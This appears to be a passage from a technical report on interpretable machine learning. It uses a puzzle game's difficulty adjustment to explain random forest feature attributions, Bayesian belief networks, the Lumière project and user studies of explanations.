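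Three trees are enough to show how the puzzle game would use a random forest. The square root of three features rounds down to one, so each split considers one randomly chosen feature. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume every bootstrap sample has the same proportions as the original records, so the mean at each tree's root is 0.4.

| Tree | Questions and predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Four or more failures? Yes: 0.8. No: 0.3. |
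| 2 | Delay under 150 ms? No: 0.3. Yes (mean 0.45): three or more failures? Yes: 0.9. No: 0.3. |
| 3 | Idle for 20 seconds or more? Yes: 0.7. No: 0.3. |

In both cases the player has failed four times and been idle for 25 seconds. The delay is 40 milliseconds in case A and 200 in case B, so only Tree 2 treats them differently.

| | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
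| Case B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The game's threshold is 0.65, so it makes the level easier in case A but not in case B. This depends on how the forest combines its trees. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) describes forests that count votes instead. In case B, two out of three trees would vote "too hard", a share of 0.67. If the game applied the same threshold to votes, it would make the level easier for a player whose real problem is the connection.

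No single path explains the 0.8 in case A. A patient developer can read three paths together, but a normal forest has hundreds, many of them long. Breiman, who developed random forests, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He thought it best to pursue accuracy first and then try to understand the model, and much later research on forests has attempted that second step.

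### Dividing one prediction among the features

One way to summarise many paths is to record how the mean changes at each question and credit the change to the feature in that question. In case A, Tree 1 moves from 0.40 to 0.80, which gives failures 0.40. Tree 2 moves from 0.40 to 0.45 when it asks about delay and from 0.45 to 0.90 when it asks about failures. Tree 3 moves from 0.40 to 0.70, which gives idle time 0.30. Adding up each feature's credit and dividing by three gives

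- failures: (0.40 + 0.45)/3 = +0.283
- delay: 0.05/3 = +0.017
- idle time: 0.30/3 = +0.100

These path contributions add up to 0.4, exactly the difference between the average prediction of 0.4 and this player's 0.8. They take little computation and use only numbers already in the trees.

However, the credit depends on the order in which a tree splits on the features. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed that a feature can lose credit when the model relies on it more. Their example is a tree that predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The average risk is 20. The tree splits on fever first, so a patient with both symptoms gets 20 points for fever and 40 for cough. They then changed the model so that a cough adds another 10 points. This makes cough more important, so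 the tree splits on it first, and its credit falls from 40 to 25.

TreeSHAP, introduced in the same paper, avoids this by averaging over every order in which the features could be revealed, as SHAP does in general. This requires working out what the tree would predict if some features were unknown. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes the usual rule: at a split on a known feature, the calculation follows the branch that matches the player's value, and at a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way.

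Trees 1 and 3 use one feature each, so their credits stay the same. In Tree 2, two thirds of the training rounds had a delay under 150 milliseconds. The expected predictions for case A are therefore

- nothing known: 0.40
- only delay known: 0.45
- only failures known: ⅔ × 0.90 + ⅓ × 0.30 = 0.70
- both known: 0.90

Failures add 0.30 if revealed before delay and 0.45 if revealed after it, an average of 0.375. Delay adds 0.05 or 0.20, an average of 0.125. For the whole forest, failures contribute (0.40 + 0.375)/3 = +0.258, delay contributes 0.125/3 = +0.042, and idle time still contributes +0.100. The total is again 0.4, but delay's share is 2.5 times its earlier size.

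TreeSHAP removes the dependence on order within a given tree, but its results still depend on how the tree is built. Suppose the random draw had offered Tree 2 failures at the root and delay at the next split. Of the 400 rounds with three or more failures, half had a delay under 150 milliseconds, so the new tree would go from 0.40 to 0.60 on failures and then from 0.60 to 0.90 on delay. It would give every player exactly the same prediction as the old one: 0.9 for someone with three or more failures and a fast connection, and 0.3 for anyone else. The credits in case A would change all the same:

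| Method | Failures / delay, if Tree 2 asks about delay first | Failures / delay, if it asks about failures first |
|---|---|---|
| Path contributions | 0.283 / 0.017 | 0.200 / 0.100 |
| Usual TreeSHAP | 0.258 / 0.042 | 0.233 / 0.067 |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | 0.250 / 0.050 | 0.250 / 0.050 |

Idle time gets 0.100 in every version. The last row uses another form of TreeSHAP, which fills in unknown features with values from real rounds instead of using the tree's branch proportions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two forms give different results whenever features are correlated, as failures and delay are here.

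Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues found the same problem with a more careful example in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023). They built two trees that compute the same function, but the feature that the usual TreeSHAP ranked first differed between them for a sizeable part of the data. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) proves a similar result with two trees whose leaves are identical. Filom and colleagues prefer the interventional form because it depends only on what the model predicts. That seems right for a developer debugging a model, although it has to evaluate combinations that may be rare, such as many failures on a connection that hardly ever causes them.

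The game could therefore tell a player in case A that the fast connection added anything from 0.017 to 0.100 to the same prediction. The reason it gives depends partly on which convention somebody chose. Some conventions suit people better than others. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 online workers the fever-and-cough tree and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. Most chose equal shares, as TreeSHAP does. A smaller group gave more to fever, and the fewest gave more to cough, as path contributions do. TreeSHAP is also fast, taking 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features.

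Other facts about the forest don't depend on a convention. Raising the delay from 40 to 200 milliseconds lowers this player's prediction by exactly 0.2. None of the credits for delay would suggest this, because attributions compare a player with the average player, while the developer is comparing case A with case B.

Attributions can also mislead about the decision the player experiences, because they explain the predicted probability but not how it compares with the 0.65 threshold. In case A, all of them give idle time 0.100. But if the player had never been idle, the forest would have predicted (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3 = 0.67, and the game would still have made the level easier.

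### Which features matter across all players

A designer often wants to know which features matter in general. *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models* (Haddouchi and Berrado, 2024) describes two standard scores for a feature's importance. One is the total reduction in the Gini index from questions about that feature. The other is the drop in accuracy when the feature's values are shuffled among players, measured for each tree on the rounds that its bootstrap sample left out.

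By the first score, failures account for 71% of the total importance in the three-tree forest, idle time for 25% and delay for 4%. But no player with a delay of 150 milliseconds or more can get an easier level, because the forest's highest possible prediction for them is 0.6. Idle time, with six times the importance, never affects the decision. The scores correctly describe how the trees separate the training data, but they don't show which inputs change a player's experience, so a designer who relied on them might drop delay from the log.

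These scores also have known biases. Gini importance inherits CART's bias toward features with many cut-offs. Lundberg and colleagues showed that both Gini importance and a count of how often the trees use a feature can fall when the model relies more on that feature. Shuffling doesn't have that defect, but it can understate the importance of correlated features. If the game logs both failures and retries, shuffling one leaves nearly the same information in the other, so both may look unimportant.

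A forest can also show which past cases it treats alike. Haddouchi and Berrado describe a proximity score, the share of trees in which two cases end in the same leaf. Cases A and B share a leaf in Trees 1 and 3, so their proximity is two thirds. A designer could use the score to find past players similar to one who complained. Plots of these scores are less reliable because they often look similar whatever the data.

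### Replacing the forest with something shorter

Every path in every tree is a rule, such as "if the delay is under 150 milliseconds and the player has failed three or more times, predict 0.9". Rule extraction looks for a small set of rules that can replace the whole forest. The inTrees method collects the paths, removes conditions that add little, and picks the rule with the lowest error. It then sets aside the cases that rule covers and repeats the selection on the rest. The result is an ordered list in which the first matching rule gives the prediction.

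Another approach is to train a single decision tree on the forest's predictions instead of the real outcomes. A developer can also pick the tree in the forest that is most like the others, or build a small new tree that uses features in much the same way as the forest.

Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 such methods on 67 real data sets and 11 simulations. None was best at everything. On the 39 data sets where the task was to predict a category, inTrees had the best average rank for matching the forest's predictions. The newly built small trees were the most compact, with two to five splits in the simulations, but they often matched the forest less closely. Picking an existing tree was a poor way to simplify the forest. In one simulation, the chosen tree had 671 splits and used all 92 features that had no effect on the outcome. The main results are rankings, so even the best method for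 a data set may not match the forest closely.

The study's most important finding for this purpose is that a replacement can match the forest's predictions while using different features. In one simulation, the method that best matched the predictions was among those with low similarity to the forest in the features used. Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations for the same reason, and access to the forest's trees doesn't solve the problem unless the method uses them. Another difficulty is practical, because by January 2026 the main public archive of R packages had removed three of the tools the study tested after problems with them went unfixed.

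A single tree can, in principle, replace a forest exactly. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) relies on the fact that a forest's prediction can change only at one of its cut-offs. The three-tree forest has cut-offs at three and four failures, 150 milliseconds of delay and 20 seconds of idle time. These divide all possible players into 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 groups, and the forest treats everyone in a group identically. The software then searches for the smallest tree that makes the same decision as the forest for every group.

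Here it would need only two questions. The game makes a level easier if the player has failed four or more times and the delay is under 150 milliseconds, and otherwise does nothing. This reduces the number of leaves from seven to three without changing any decisions. Idle time is dropped because it never affected the decision, while delay is one of the two questions although its importance is only 4%.

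Real forests rarely shrink so well. Vidal and colleagues used six data sets and small forests of ten trees, each at most three questions deep. The forests averaged 51 leaves in total. The shallowest single tree that reproduced a forest exactly averaged 567 leaves, and the one with the fewest leaves still averaged 227. Many of these leaves covered combinations that no training case had. Removing them left an average of 33 leaves and lowered accuracy only from 80.4% to 80.3%. However, the pruned tree is no longer an exact copy, so its prediction for an unusual new player may differ from the forest's.

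The researchers chose data sets where a forest clearly beat a single CART tree, so the pruned trees kept an advantage that a tree grown in the ordinary way would have lacked. A team with such a tree could deploy it in place of the forest. But the search time grows exponentially with the number of features, and a forest of 500 deep trees is unlikely to yield a tree that fits on a page.

### Whether a forest counts as interpretable

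Most researchers who classify random forests treat them as black boxes. Rudin groups them with neural networks as complex classifiers and contrasts these with simple ones such as logistic regression. Billa and colleagues included two kinds of decision tree among the sixteen interpretable methods in their 2026 benchmark, but no forests. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) give a random forest as an example of a black box and call even a single tree interpretable only if it is of reasonable size.

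Some experiments depend on classifying random forests as black boxes. In *Are you sure?*, Burkart, Robert and Huber (2020) asked 80 people to predict students' grades and let them revise each prediction after seeing a model's advice. The interpretable model was a linear regression, and the black box was a random forest, which some participants saw with an explanation and some without. People didn't follow the regression more than the forest, but this is weak evidence about interpretability because the researchers also told participants how accurate their model was. The forest's average error was 2.90 points on a 20-point scale and the regression's was 4.64, so following the forest more would have been reasonable.

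By contrast, *Statistical Crime Linkage* (2025), which assesses methods for British police, rates forests "adequately Explainable" and "adequately Transparent" because the method is standard, other people can reproduce it, and a representative tree can summarise it. But in Mairhöfer and colleagues' comparison, a tree chosen from the forest was often large, though it used much the same features as the forest. When the task was to predict a quantity, the tree's predictions were also comparatively far from the forest's. According to Haddouchi and Berrado, people can understand how the software builds a forest, but the finished forest is a black box because it has so many deep trees.

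A better argument for forests is that they allow exact answers to certain questions. Their cut-offs divide players into a finite number of groups, so software can work out which change to the inputs would alter a decision. In case B, reducing the delay to under 150 milliseconds would alter it. Each cut-off also applies to a named feature, whereas the internal values of a neural network usually have no meaning a person would recognise. A forest whose inputs are unlabelled scores loses most of these advantages.

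Simpler models aren't always easier to learn from. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) simulated deaths that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship more curved, a linear model began to weight irrelevant features, even when it was as accurate as a set of boosted trees (trees trained one after another, each correcting the errors so far). A designer reading the linear model's weights would have understood the model but drawn the wrong conclusions about the people. The experiment used boosted trees, so it is only indirect evidence for random forests.

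Lipton's three meanings of "interpretable" apply to a random forest to different degrees. A forest of hundreds of trees is not simulatable, because nobody can work through it in reasonable time. It is partly decomposable, because each question has a clear meaning, but a question's effect on the final decision depends on all the other trees. The training procedure is easy to describe, but it relies on chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different forests. It is fair to call such a forest "partly interpretable" if that means a developer can inspect any part and get exact answers to queries about the whole forest, but misleading if it suggests that a player or designer could read the forest and see why a level changed. Size matters more here than whether the model is a tree or a forest, since the forest of three trees is easy to follow and a single tree with 671 splits is not.

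Schwartz and colleagues give "partially interpretable" a stricter meaning, which might suit a product better. In their models, a small tree decides the easy cases and passes the hard ones to a black box, which could be a random forest. Because the tree chooses which cases to pass on, a person can always see why a case went to the black box. In one test on bird images, a tree up to eight questions deep matched the accuracy of a neural network with 60,000 parameters while fully explaining 57% of the cases. A game built this way could show an exact reason whenever the tree decided, and state that none was available for the rest.

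## Bayesian belief networks: how they reason about a user and how people read them

The three-tree forest correctly left the level unchanged in case B, but it estimated only the probability that the level was too hard, not the probability of the other possible cause, a slow connection. A Bayesian belief network can include both causes, and software can calculate the probability of either from whatever the game has observed. Similar networks estimate whether a headset user is becoming sick or what a student has learned. People often draw the wrong conclusions from these networks' graphs, even though the graphs look easy to read.

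### A network with two causes

A network represents each variable as a node. An arrow runs from a parent node to a node whose probability depends directly on it, and the arrows never form a loop. Each node has a table with its probability for every combination of its parents' values. A node without parents has a single starting probability, called its prior.

The network for the puzzle game has three nodes. "Too hard" and "slow connection" each have an arrow to "repeated failure". The developer gives "too hard" a prior of 0.4, the share of rounds that players rated too hard, and "slow connection" a prior of 0.1. The probability of repeated failure is 0.95 if the level is too hard and the connection is slow, 0.8 if only the level is too hard, 0.7 if only the connection is slow, and 0.1 if neither is true.

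Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (2025), give the rule that combines such tables into one model. The probability of any complete set of values is the product of one entry from each table:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid \text{Parents}(X_i))$$

With $H$ for "too hard", $S$ for "slow connection" and $F$ for "repeated failure", this becomes $P(H,S,F) = P(H)\,P(S)\,P(F \mid H,S)$. The factorisation reduces the number of probabilities somebody has to supply. In a lung cancer example from the same paper, pollution and smoking affect cancer, which affects an X-ray result and breathlessness. Listing the probability of every combination of values for these five two-valued variables would take 31 separate numbers, but the network needs only 10.

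Suppose a player has failed repeatedly and the game knows nothing about the connection. Four combinations of causes are possible:

| Too hard? | Slow connection? | Probability together with repeated failure | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.038 | 0.09 |
| Yes | No | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288 | 0.68 |
| No | Yes | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.042 | 0.10 |
| No | No | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.054 | 0.13 |

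The four products add up to 0.422, the overall probability of repeated failure. The level is too hard in the top two rows, so the probability that it is too hard rises from 0.4 to (0.038 + 0.288)/0.422 = 0.77. That is above the game's threshold of 0.65, so the game makes the level easier. The probability of a slow connection, calculated from the same table, rises from 0.1 to (0.038 + 0.042)/0.422 = 0.19.

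Listing every combination works only for small networks. A network of 37 two-valued variables has more than 137 billion combinations, so software uses methods such as variable elimination, which removes variables one at a time by summing over their possible values.

### How one cause explains away another

Now suppose the game checks the connection. If the connection is good, only the second and fourth rows remain possible, and the probability that the level is too hard becomes 0.288/(0.288 + 0.054) = 0.84. If the connection is slow, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability becomes 0.038/(0.038 + 0.042) = 0.475.

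This fall from 0.77 to 0.475 is an example of explaining away, in which evidence for one cause makes another cause of the same effect less probable. Before any failures, learning that the connection was slow would have left the probability at 0.4, because a slow connection doesn't make a level any easier. After the failures, it lowers the probability because it accounts for failures that the game would otherwise have attributed to the level.

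In *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, Derks and de Waal (2021) call this inter-causal reasoning and distinguish it from predictive reasoning, which goes from causes to effects, and diagnostic reasoning, which goes from effects to causes. In the puzzle game, predictive reasoning raises the probability of repeated failure from 0.42 to 0.80 when the connection is slow. In their medical example of explaining away, a patient has either tuberculosis or lung cancer, and confirming tuberculosis makes lung cancer less probable.

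In case A the connection is good, so the game should make the level easier. In case B the connection is slow and the probability that the level is too hard, 0.475, is below the threshold, so the game should display a connection warning instead. That probability is still higher than the prior of 0.4, though, and the level may well be too hard as well. If the player keeps failing after the connection recovers, the network will support making the level easier.

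The game would normally measure input delay, which is imperfect evidence of a slow connection. The developer could add a node for "delay of at least 200 milliseconds", with a probability of 0.9 on a slow connection and 0.05 on a good one. In case B, the probability of a slow connection would be 0.81, and the probability that the level is too hard would be 0.55. The delay would explain away less of the failure than knowing for certain that the connection was slow, but the game would make the same decision.

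A developer can also check whether the game has enough information to act. Derks and de Waal describe a measure called same-decision probability, the chance that a decision would stay the same if the missing information were known. When a player fails repeatedly and the connection speed is unknown, the game makes the level easier. Finding that the connection was slow would reverse that decision, and the probability of a slow connection is 0.19. The same-decision probability is therefore 0.81, so about one in five of these adaptations would change if the game checked the connection first.

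Derks and de Waal also recommend sensitivity analysis, which varies the numbers in the tables to see which of them affect a decision. This is useful when the numbers are partly guesses. For example, the developer might doubt that a slow connection alone causes repeated failure 70% of the time. Even if the true figure were 35%, the game would still leave the level unchanged on a slow connection.

Someone who sees the graph without the probability tables cannot tell whether one cause explains away another. Suppose players can cope with a hard level or a slow connection but not both, so that the probability of repeated failure is 0.9 with both causes, 0.2 with either one alone and 0.1 with neither. The graph would look the same, but after repeated failure, learning that the connection was slow would raise the probability that the level was too hard from 0.62 to 0.75.

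### When an arrow means a cause

Babakov and colleagues note that people can often read arrows as causes, especially in a network that someone built as a causal model. When software learned the arrows from data, they may show only that the variables depend on each other.

Software could learn a two-node network with an arrow from "repeated failure" to "too hard", in which repeated failure has a prior of 0.42 and "too hard" has a probability of 0.77 after repeated failure and 0.13 otherwise. A network with the arrow reversed could make the same predictions. But a designer who read the first network's arrow as causal would conclude that failing makes a level harder, and that making the level easier would not reduce failures.

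Knowing which variable is the cause matters for adaptation because the game changes the level's difficulty as well as observing it. A developer usually can't tell from records of two variables which one is the cause. A third variable sometimes helps. For example, if difficulty and connection speed are unrelated overall but related among players who failed, that pattern fits a network in which both have arrows pointing to failure. A developer can also use knowledge of how the game works, or make levels easier for a random group of players and see whether they fail less.

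### Lumière and the Office Assistant

An early attempt to bring a Bayesian belief network into a mass-market product began at Microsoft Research in 1993. *The Lumiere Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a system that inferred a software user's needs from their background, actions and any typed questions. Parts of the Office Assistant in Office 97, often remembered as an animated paper clip, grew out of this work.

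Horvitz and colleagues first tested whether human experts could recognise users' goals by watching their screens. They gave people tasks in Excel and told them that an experimental help system would offer advice. The advice actually came from the experts, who were typing it in another room. They were able to recognise people's goals, but found it difficult and were usually uncertain.

People took bad advice seriously even when it was irrelevant, and started trying the features it mentioned. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed correctly, and gave more advice of the same kind. Their advice was changing the behavior they used as evidence, as a game's adaptations can. With practice, the experts became more cautious, broke their advice into small steps, and began it with phrases such as "if you are trying to do x".

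These sessions also showed which behaviours were worth tracking, including searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, undoing an action, and doing something the long way when a shortcut existed. In one small network, the user's expertise and the task's difficulty affect whether the user needs help. Needing help makes pauses and menu searches more likely, but distraction can also cause a pause. Evidence of distraction would therefore explain away a pause, just as a slow connection explains away failure. Idle time in the puzzle game is ambiguous for the same reason.

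The researchers worked with the Excel team on special versions of the program that reported mouse and keyboard events, to supply the network with observations. They also wrote a language for defining patterns such as "no action for a certain time after scrolling". Experts decided how long an observation should count in full and how quickly its influence should fade afterwards, sometimes using a half-life measured in user actions. The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems and recognised about 600 terms in typed questions.

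Whether to interrupt a user depends on the consequences of interrupting as well as the probability that they need help. The project's design called for the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. As with the decision to make a level easier in the puzzle game, this leads to a probability threshold. If an unwelcome interruption harms the user three times as much as welcome help benefits them, the system should offer help only when the probability that the user wants it is above 0.75.

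The prototype let users set this threshold themselves, with a control in the help window that the researchers compared to a volume control. In the puzzle game, by contrast, the designer decides how much an unnecessary adaptation matters. The researchers also experimented with setting the threshold from a cost-benefit analysis. If the user ignored an offer, the window showed a brief apology and closed. The system then waited until the most likely topics had changed before making another offer.

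Office 97 kept the Bayesian inference about users' goals and added an animated character to present the results. It also used detailed information about the current document and view. But much of the prototype's design did not reach the product:

| | Excel prototype | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems in Excel | Up to thousands of goals in each program, modelled in less depth |
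| Evidence from actions | Patterns of events over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from actions | Analysed without context or recent actions |
| User's skill | Stored in a lasting profile | Not considered |
| When inferred help appeared | On request, or when its probability passed the user's threshold | Only on request |

The Assistant has a reputation for interrupting people. But according to Horvitz and colleagues, the product did not use the estimate of whether someone would welcome help, so its reputation is not evidence against that part of the design. There is little evidence for it either, because the paper reports no trial of whether the prototype's offers saved people time.

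Lumière also showed users little of its reasoning. The help window listed topics in order of probability, without the evidence behind them. Lumière's designers could inspect the network, but users could not see what had triggered the help, such as two menu searches and a pause.

### Turning a calculation into sentences

Someone explaining a network's conclusion first has to choose which facts to mention. One option is the most probable explanation, which is the most likely combination of values for all the unobserved variables. In the puzzle game, after repeated failure, the most probable explanation is that the level is too hard and the connection is good, a combination with a probability of 0.68.

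Complete explanations soon become long. *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* (Butz, 2024) gives a written one for a breast cancer network with 16 variables. Four were known, so the text had to cover the other twelve, including the shape and margin of a mass that, according to the same explanation, was probably absent. Butz thought that physicians might understand it, but conceded that it was not trivial.

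The most relevant explanation is usually shorter. It is the set of values, however small, that does most to make the evidence more probable. The score for an explanation $x$ of evidence $e$ is

$$\frac{P(e \mid x)}{P(e \mid \text{not } x)}.$$

"Too hard" scores 0.815/0.16 = 5.1. Adding "and the connection is good" lowers the score to 3.8, so the most relevant explanation is "too hard" alone. Derks and de Waal give a similar example with a breathless patient. The most probable explanation included smoking, bronchitis and several facts that had little to do with breathing, but the most relevant explanation was just bronchitis.

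People seem to prefer the more selective kind of explanation. *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments* (Pacer, Williams and colleagues, 2013) describes one experiment in which people gave the best explanation for an event, and another in which they rated explanations supplied by the researchers. In both, the most relevant explanation matched people's judgements better than the most probable one. A method that builds a tree of causes also did well. A game would therefore do better to name the main cause than to describe everything it has inferred about the player.

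In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) show how the evidence led to a conclusion by tracing paths through the network. Their software finds the paths from the observations to the variable in question and calculates how each step changes the probabilities. If the combined effect of two paths differs from what their separate effects would suggest, it treats them as one argument. It then ranks the arguments by strength and writes out the strongest in sentences.

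The software describes each step with words such as "strongly", "moderately" and "weakly", depending on how much the step changes the logarithm of the odds. Repeated failure multiplies the odds that the level is too hard by 5.1, from 0.67 to 3.4. The natural logarithm of 5.1 is 1.6, which is within the range of 1 to 10 that counts as "strongly". On a slow connection, failure multiplies the odds by only 1.36, which counts as "weakly".

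The software can use a contrast to describe explaining away. Its template, adapted to case B, would produce something like "Usually, if the player fails repeatedly, the level is too hard. Since the connection is slow, we cannot be more certain that the level is too hard." This explanation includes the right facts, but few players would guess from it that the probability had fallen from 0.77 to 0.475.

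The explanations are also only approximate. Sevilla and colleagues combined the effects of the arguments for seven networks of 5 to 37 nodes and compared the results with those of a standard inference method. The average error for a network was between 0.07 and 0.14, and the arguments tended to overstate the evidence. The two sets of results were strongly correlated, so the method generally identified the right evidence. But an error of 0.14 could turn the game's 0.77 into 0.63, which is below its threshold. Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations of black boxes therefore applies here too, even though the network itself can be inspected.

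In a small test, the researchers recruited 25 people from their professional network and used the answers of 21. On a five-point scale, participants gave the path explanations 4.1 for helping them understand the change in probability, compared with 3.24 for a plain description of the change and 3.15 for an earlier method that lists the evidence for and against the conclusion. Participants were rating their own understanding, and the researchers did not test whether it was correct.

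### What people say they understand

Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience*, surveyed people about four ways of explaining a network. They made the survey a detective game to keep it accessible and interesting. Participants investigated the death of Mark, whose body had stab wounds. Jane had been present and admitted having a knife. Notes from the participants' assistants presented the same evidence in five forms: the four explanations (competing scenarios, chains of argument, a list of influential evidence and a most probable explanation) and the plain network.

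Butz's later thesis makes clear that the survey measured whether people felt confident that they understood, even if they didn't. It was largely a study of opinions and confusions, so it can't show which method leads to the most correct answers. While preparing the survey, the researchers found that some explanations used their own terms, such as numbered "levels" of detail, which they had to explain before participants could read the explanations.

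Babakov and colleagues recruited 124 people online in 2025, all with at least a technical or community college education. After a short introduction to networks, participants took a five-question quiz. When asked to pick an example of a node, only 65% chose correctly, and 22 people chose a probability instead. Participants did better on the reasoning questions, where 84% identified the right causal statement and 85% knew that evidence can change probabilities against the direction of an arrow. The introduction left out reasoning between causes, including explaining away, because the researchers thought it might be too difficult for the general public.

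In the main task, participants saw a prediction about a car accident. In one version, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and medical treatment had cost about $10,000. Together, these facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants rated the prediction, then saw and rated a path explanation made with Sevilla and colleagues' method.

Most people found the prediction clear and reasonably well justified, but the vast majority still wanted an explanation. After reading one, most agreed that it was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust. The paper concludes that explanations significantly improved understanding and trust, but it gives no effect size. A proper one can't be calculated from these ratings, because participants rated different statements before and after the explanation and the study had no comparison group. The results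 also cover only 88 people, because the researchers excluded most of the others for finishing too quickly or getting fewer than four quiz answers right, which leaves out people who struggled with the basics.

The written comments are more informative. Participants wanted to know how much each fact had contributed and where the starting probabilities came from. Some also noticed an apparent contradiction. According to the text, the evidence "weakly" raised the likelihood of severe damage, but the graph showed a large increase. Both were correct, because the text described one path and the graph showed the effect of all the evidence. A game that described one path and displayed an overall probability could cause the same confusion.

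### What people can work out

Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) tested comprehension directly in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*. They also had 124 participants, but a different group, whom they randomly assigned to see a network with a written explanation, a visual one, both, or neither. The visual explanation used colours to show the size and direction of each effect, and animations to follow the evidence from arrow to arrow.

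Both kinds of explanation described how much each observation changed the result, given everything else already known. If observations interacted, the explanations gave each one's effect with and without the others. In the puzzle game, such an explanation could show that repeated failure raises the probability that the level is too hard by 37 percentage points if the connection speed is unknown, but by only 7.5 points if the connection is known to be slow. This shows explaining away more clearly than the contrast template does.

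One test network covered an invented skin condition with two possible causes, visiting a beach and using a sunscreen. People who visited the beach were more likely to use the sunscreen, so sunscreen use was evidence of a visit. Learning that someone had used it raised the probability of the condition by 28 points overall, because the effect through the beach outweighed the direct arrow from sunscreen to condition, which lowered the probability by 4 points. A reader who followed only the direct arrow would have expected the probability to fall.

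The table shows how much each kind of explanation multiplied the odds of a correct answer, compared with the network alone:

| Question | Written | Visual | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does this observation change the result? | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| How do two causes of the same effect interact? | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Which path carries the influence? | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

For example, if 40% of people would have answered correctly without an explanation, an odds ratio of 3.9 means that 72% would with one. The gains ranged from 0.21 to 0.51 marks on questions worth one mark each. These effects are large, even for questions about explaining away, where the gains were smallest.

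Combining words and pictures was clearly better than pictures alone for questions about a single observation. The paper also reports that the combination was better than words alone for questions about paths, but the comparison in its appendix gives a p-value of 0.075, which is above the usual threshold for statistical significance. The visual group also happened to score lower on a test of spatial reasoning, although adjusting for this did not change the conclusions.

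The size of the gains partly reflects the design of the test, because the explanations contained the information these questions asked for, while the group without explanations had to work it out. Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that people could take answers quite directly from the text. Three further questions required participants to combine an explanation with their own reasoning about the network, for example to predict the effect of a new observation. None of the explanations produced a detectable improvement on these. Three questions might be too few to detect a small benefit, but the result suggests that people learned what the explanation stated without learning to reason with the network.

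Explanations did not make the task easy. Across all four groups, the median score was 62% on one network and 52% on the other. Another 55 people never reached the main test because they dropped out, ran out of time or scored under half on the introductory questions. The networks were small, and the researchers wrote the explanations by hand. They expect their approach to work poorly for large networks, which have too many arrows and interactions to describe.

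### Clear parts, unclear conclusions

Each part of a Bayesian network can be clear even when its conclusions are hard to follow. A table entry describes one node and its parents, but a conclusion may depend on every table along several paths. According to research that Nyberg and colleagues cite, even experts can't foresee how evidence will travel through a long series of tables, or which of several paths will have the strongest effect. *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021), an early report on the detective survey, adds that networks don't imitate human reasoning. In Lipton's terms, the three-node puzzle network is simulatable because a person can check it with four multiplications, but a network of 37 nodes is at best decomposable.

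Users may not find an interpretable model clearer than a black box with a post-hoc explanation. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten Italian hospital doctors to judge predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to be admitted. The doctors rated a Bayesian network lowest on how understandable it was and how much it helped them decide, and rated SHAP values for a black-box model highest. The sample was very small, and the researchers suggest that the doctors may not have had enough training to read the network.

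The doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, although the researchers had chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Their preference for SHAP therefore doesn't show that it helped them judge the predictions better. Each doctor saw all three kinds of explanation before answering, so we can't tell whether any one of them encouraged the doctors to agree too often. But the result is a warning against choosing a model because people find its explanations easy to read.

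People may understand a network better when they can use it. In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (2020), people without specialist knowledge who had a tool for building networks and brief training in it solved complicated probability problems better than a group that had only general training in reasoning about probability. Participants in Nyberg and colleagues' study couldn't experiment with the network, because the researchers had removed the usual controls for adding observations and looking at the tables. A game could let the player in case B select "my connection is slow" and watch the warning replace the easier level, so the player would see how the connection affects the decision without reading a graph or a table.

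## How much predictive accuracy an interpretable model gives up

Letting players correct a Bayesian network is of little use if the network misjudges them far more often than a model nobody can read. Researchers disagree about how often a studio has to choose between interpretability and accuracy. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) summarises the debate. Some hold that a model simple enough to follow must miss some of what the data contain, which makes it less accurate. Others accept this in theory but think the loss is rare in practice, and would use the interpretable model by default.

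The evidence mostly suggests that interpretable models lose little accuracy on tabular data, meaning rows and columns whose features make sense to a person, such as failures and idle time. The loss is often one or two percentage points, and sometimes nothing. It can be much larger when a model has to work from raw text, images or long records of behaviour.

### The case that the trade-off is a myth

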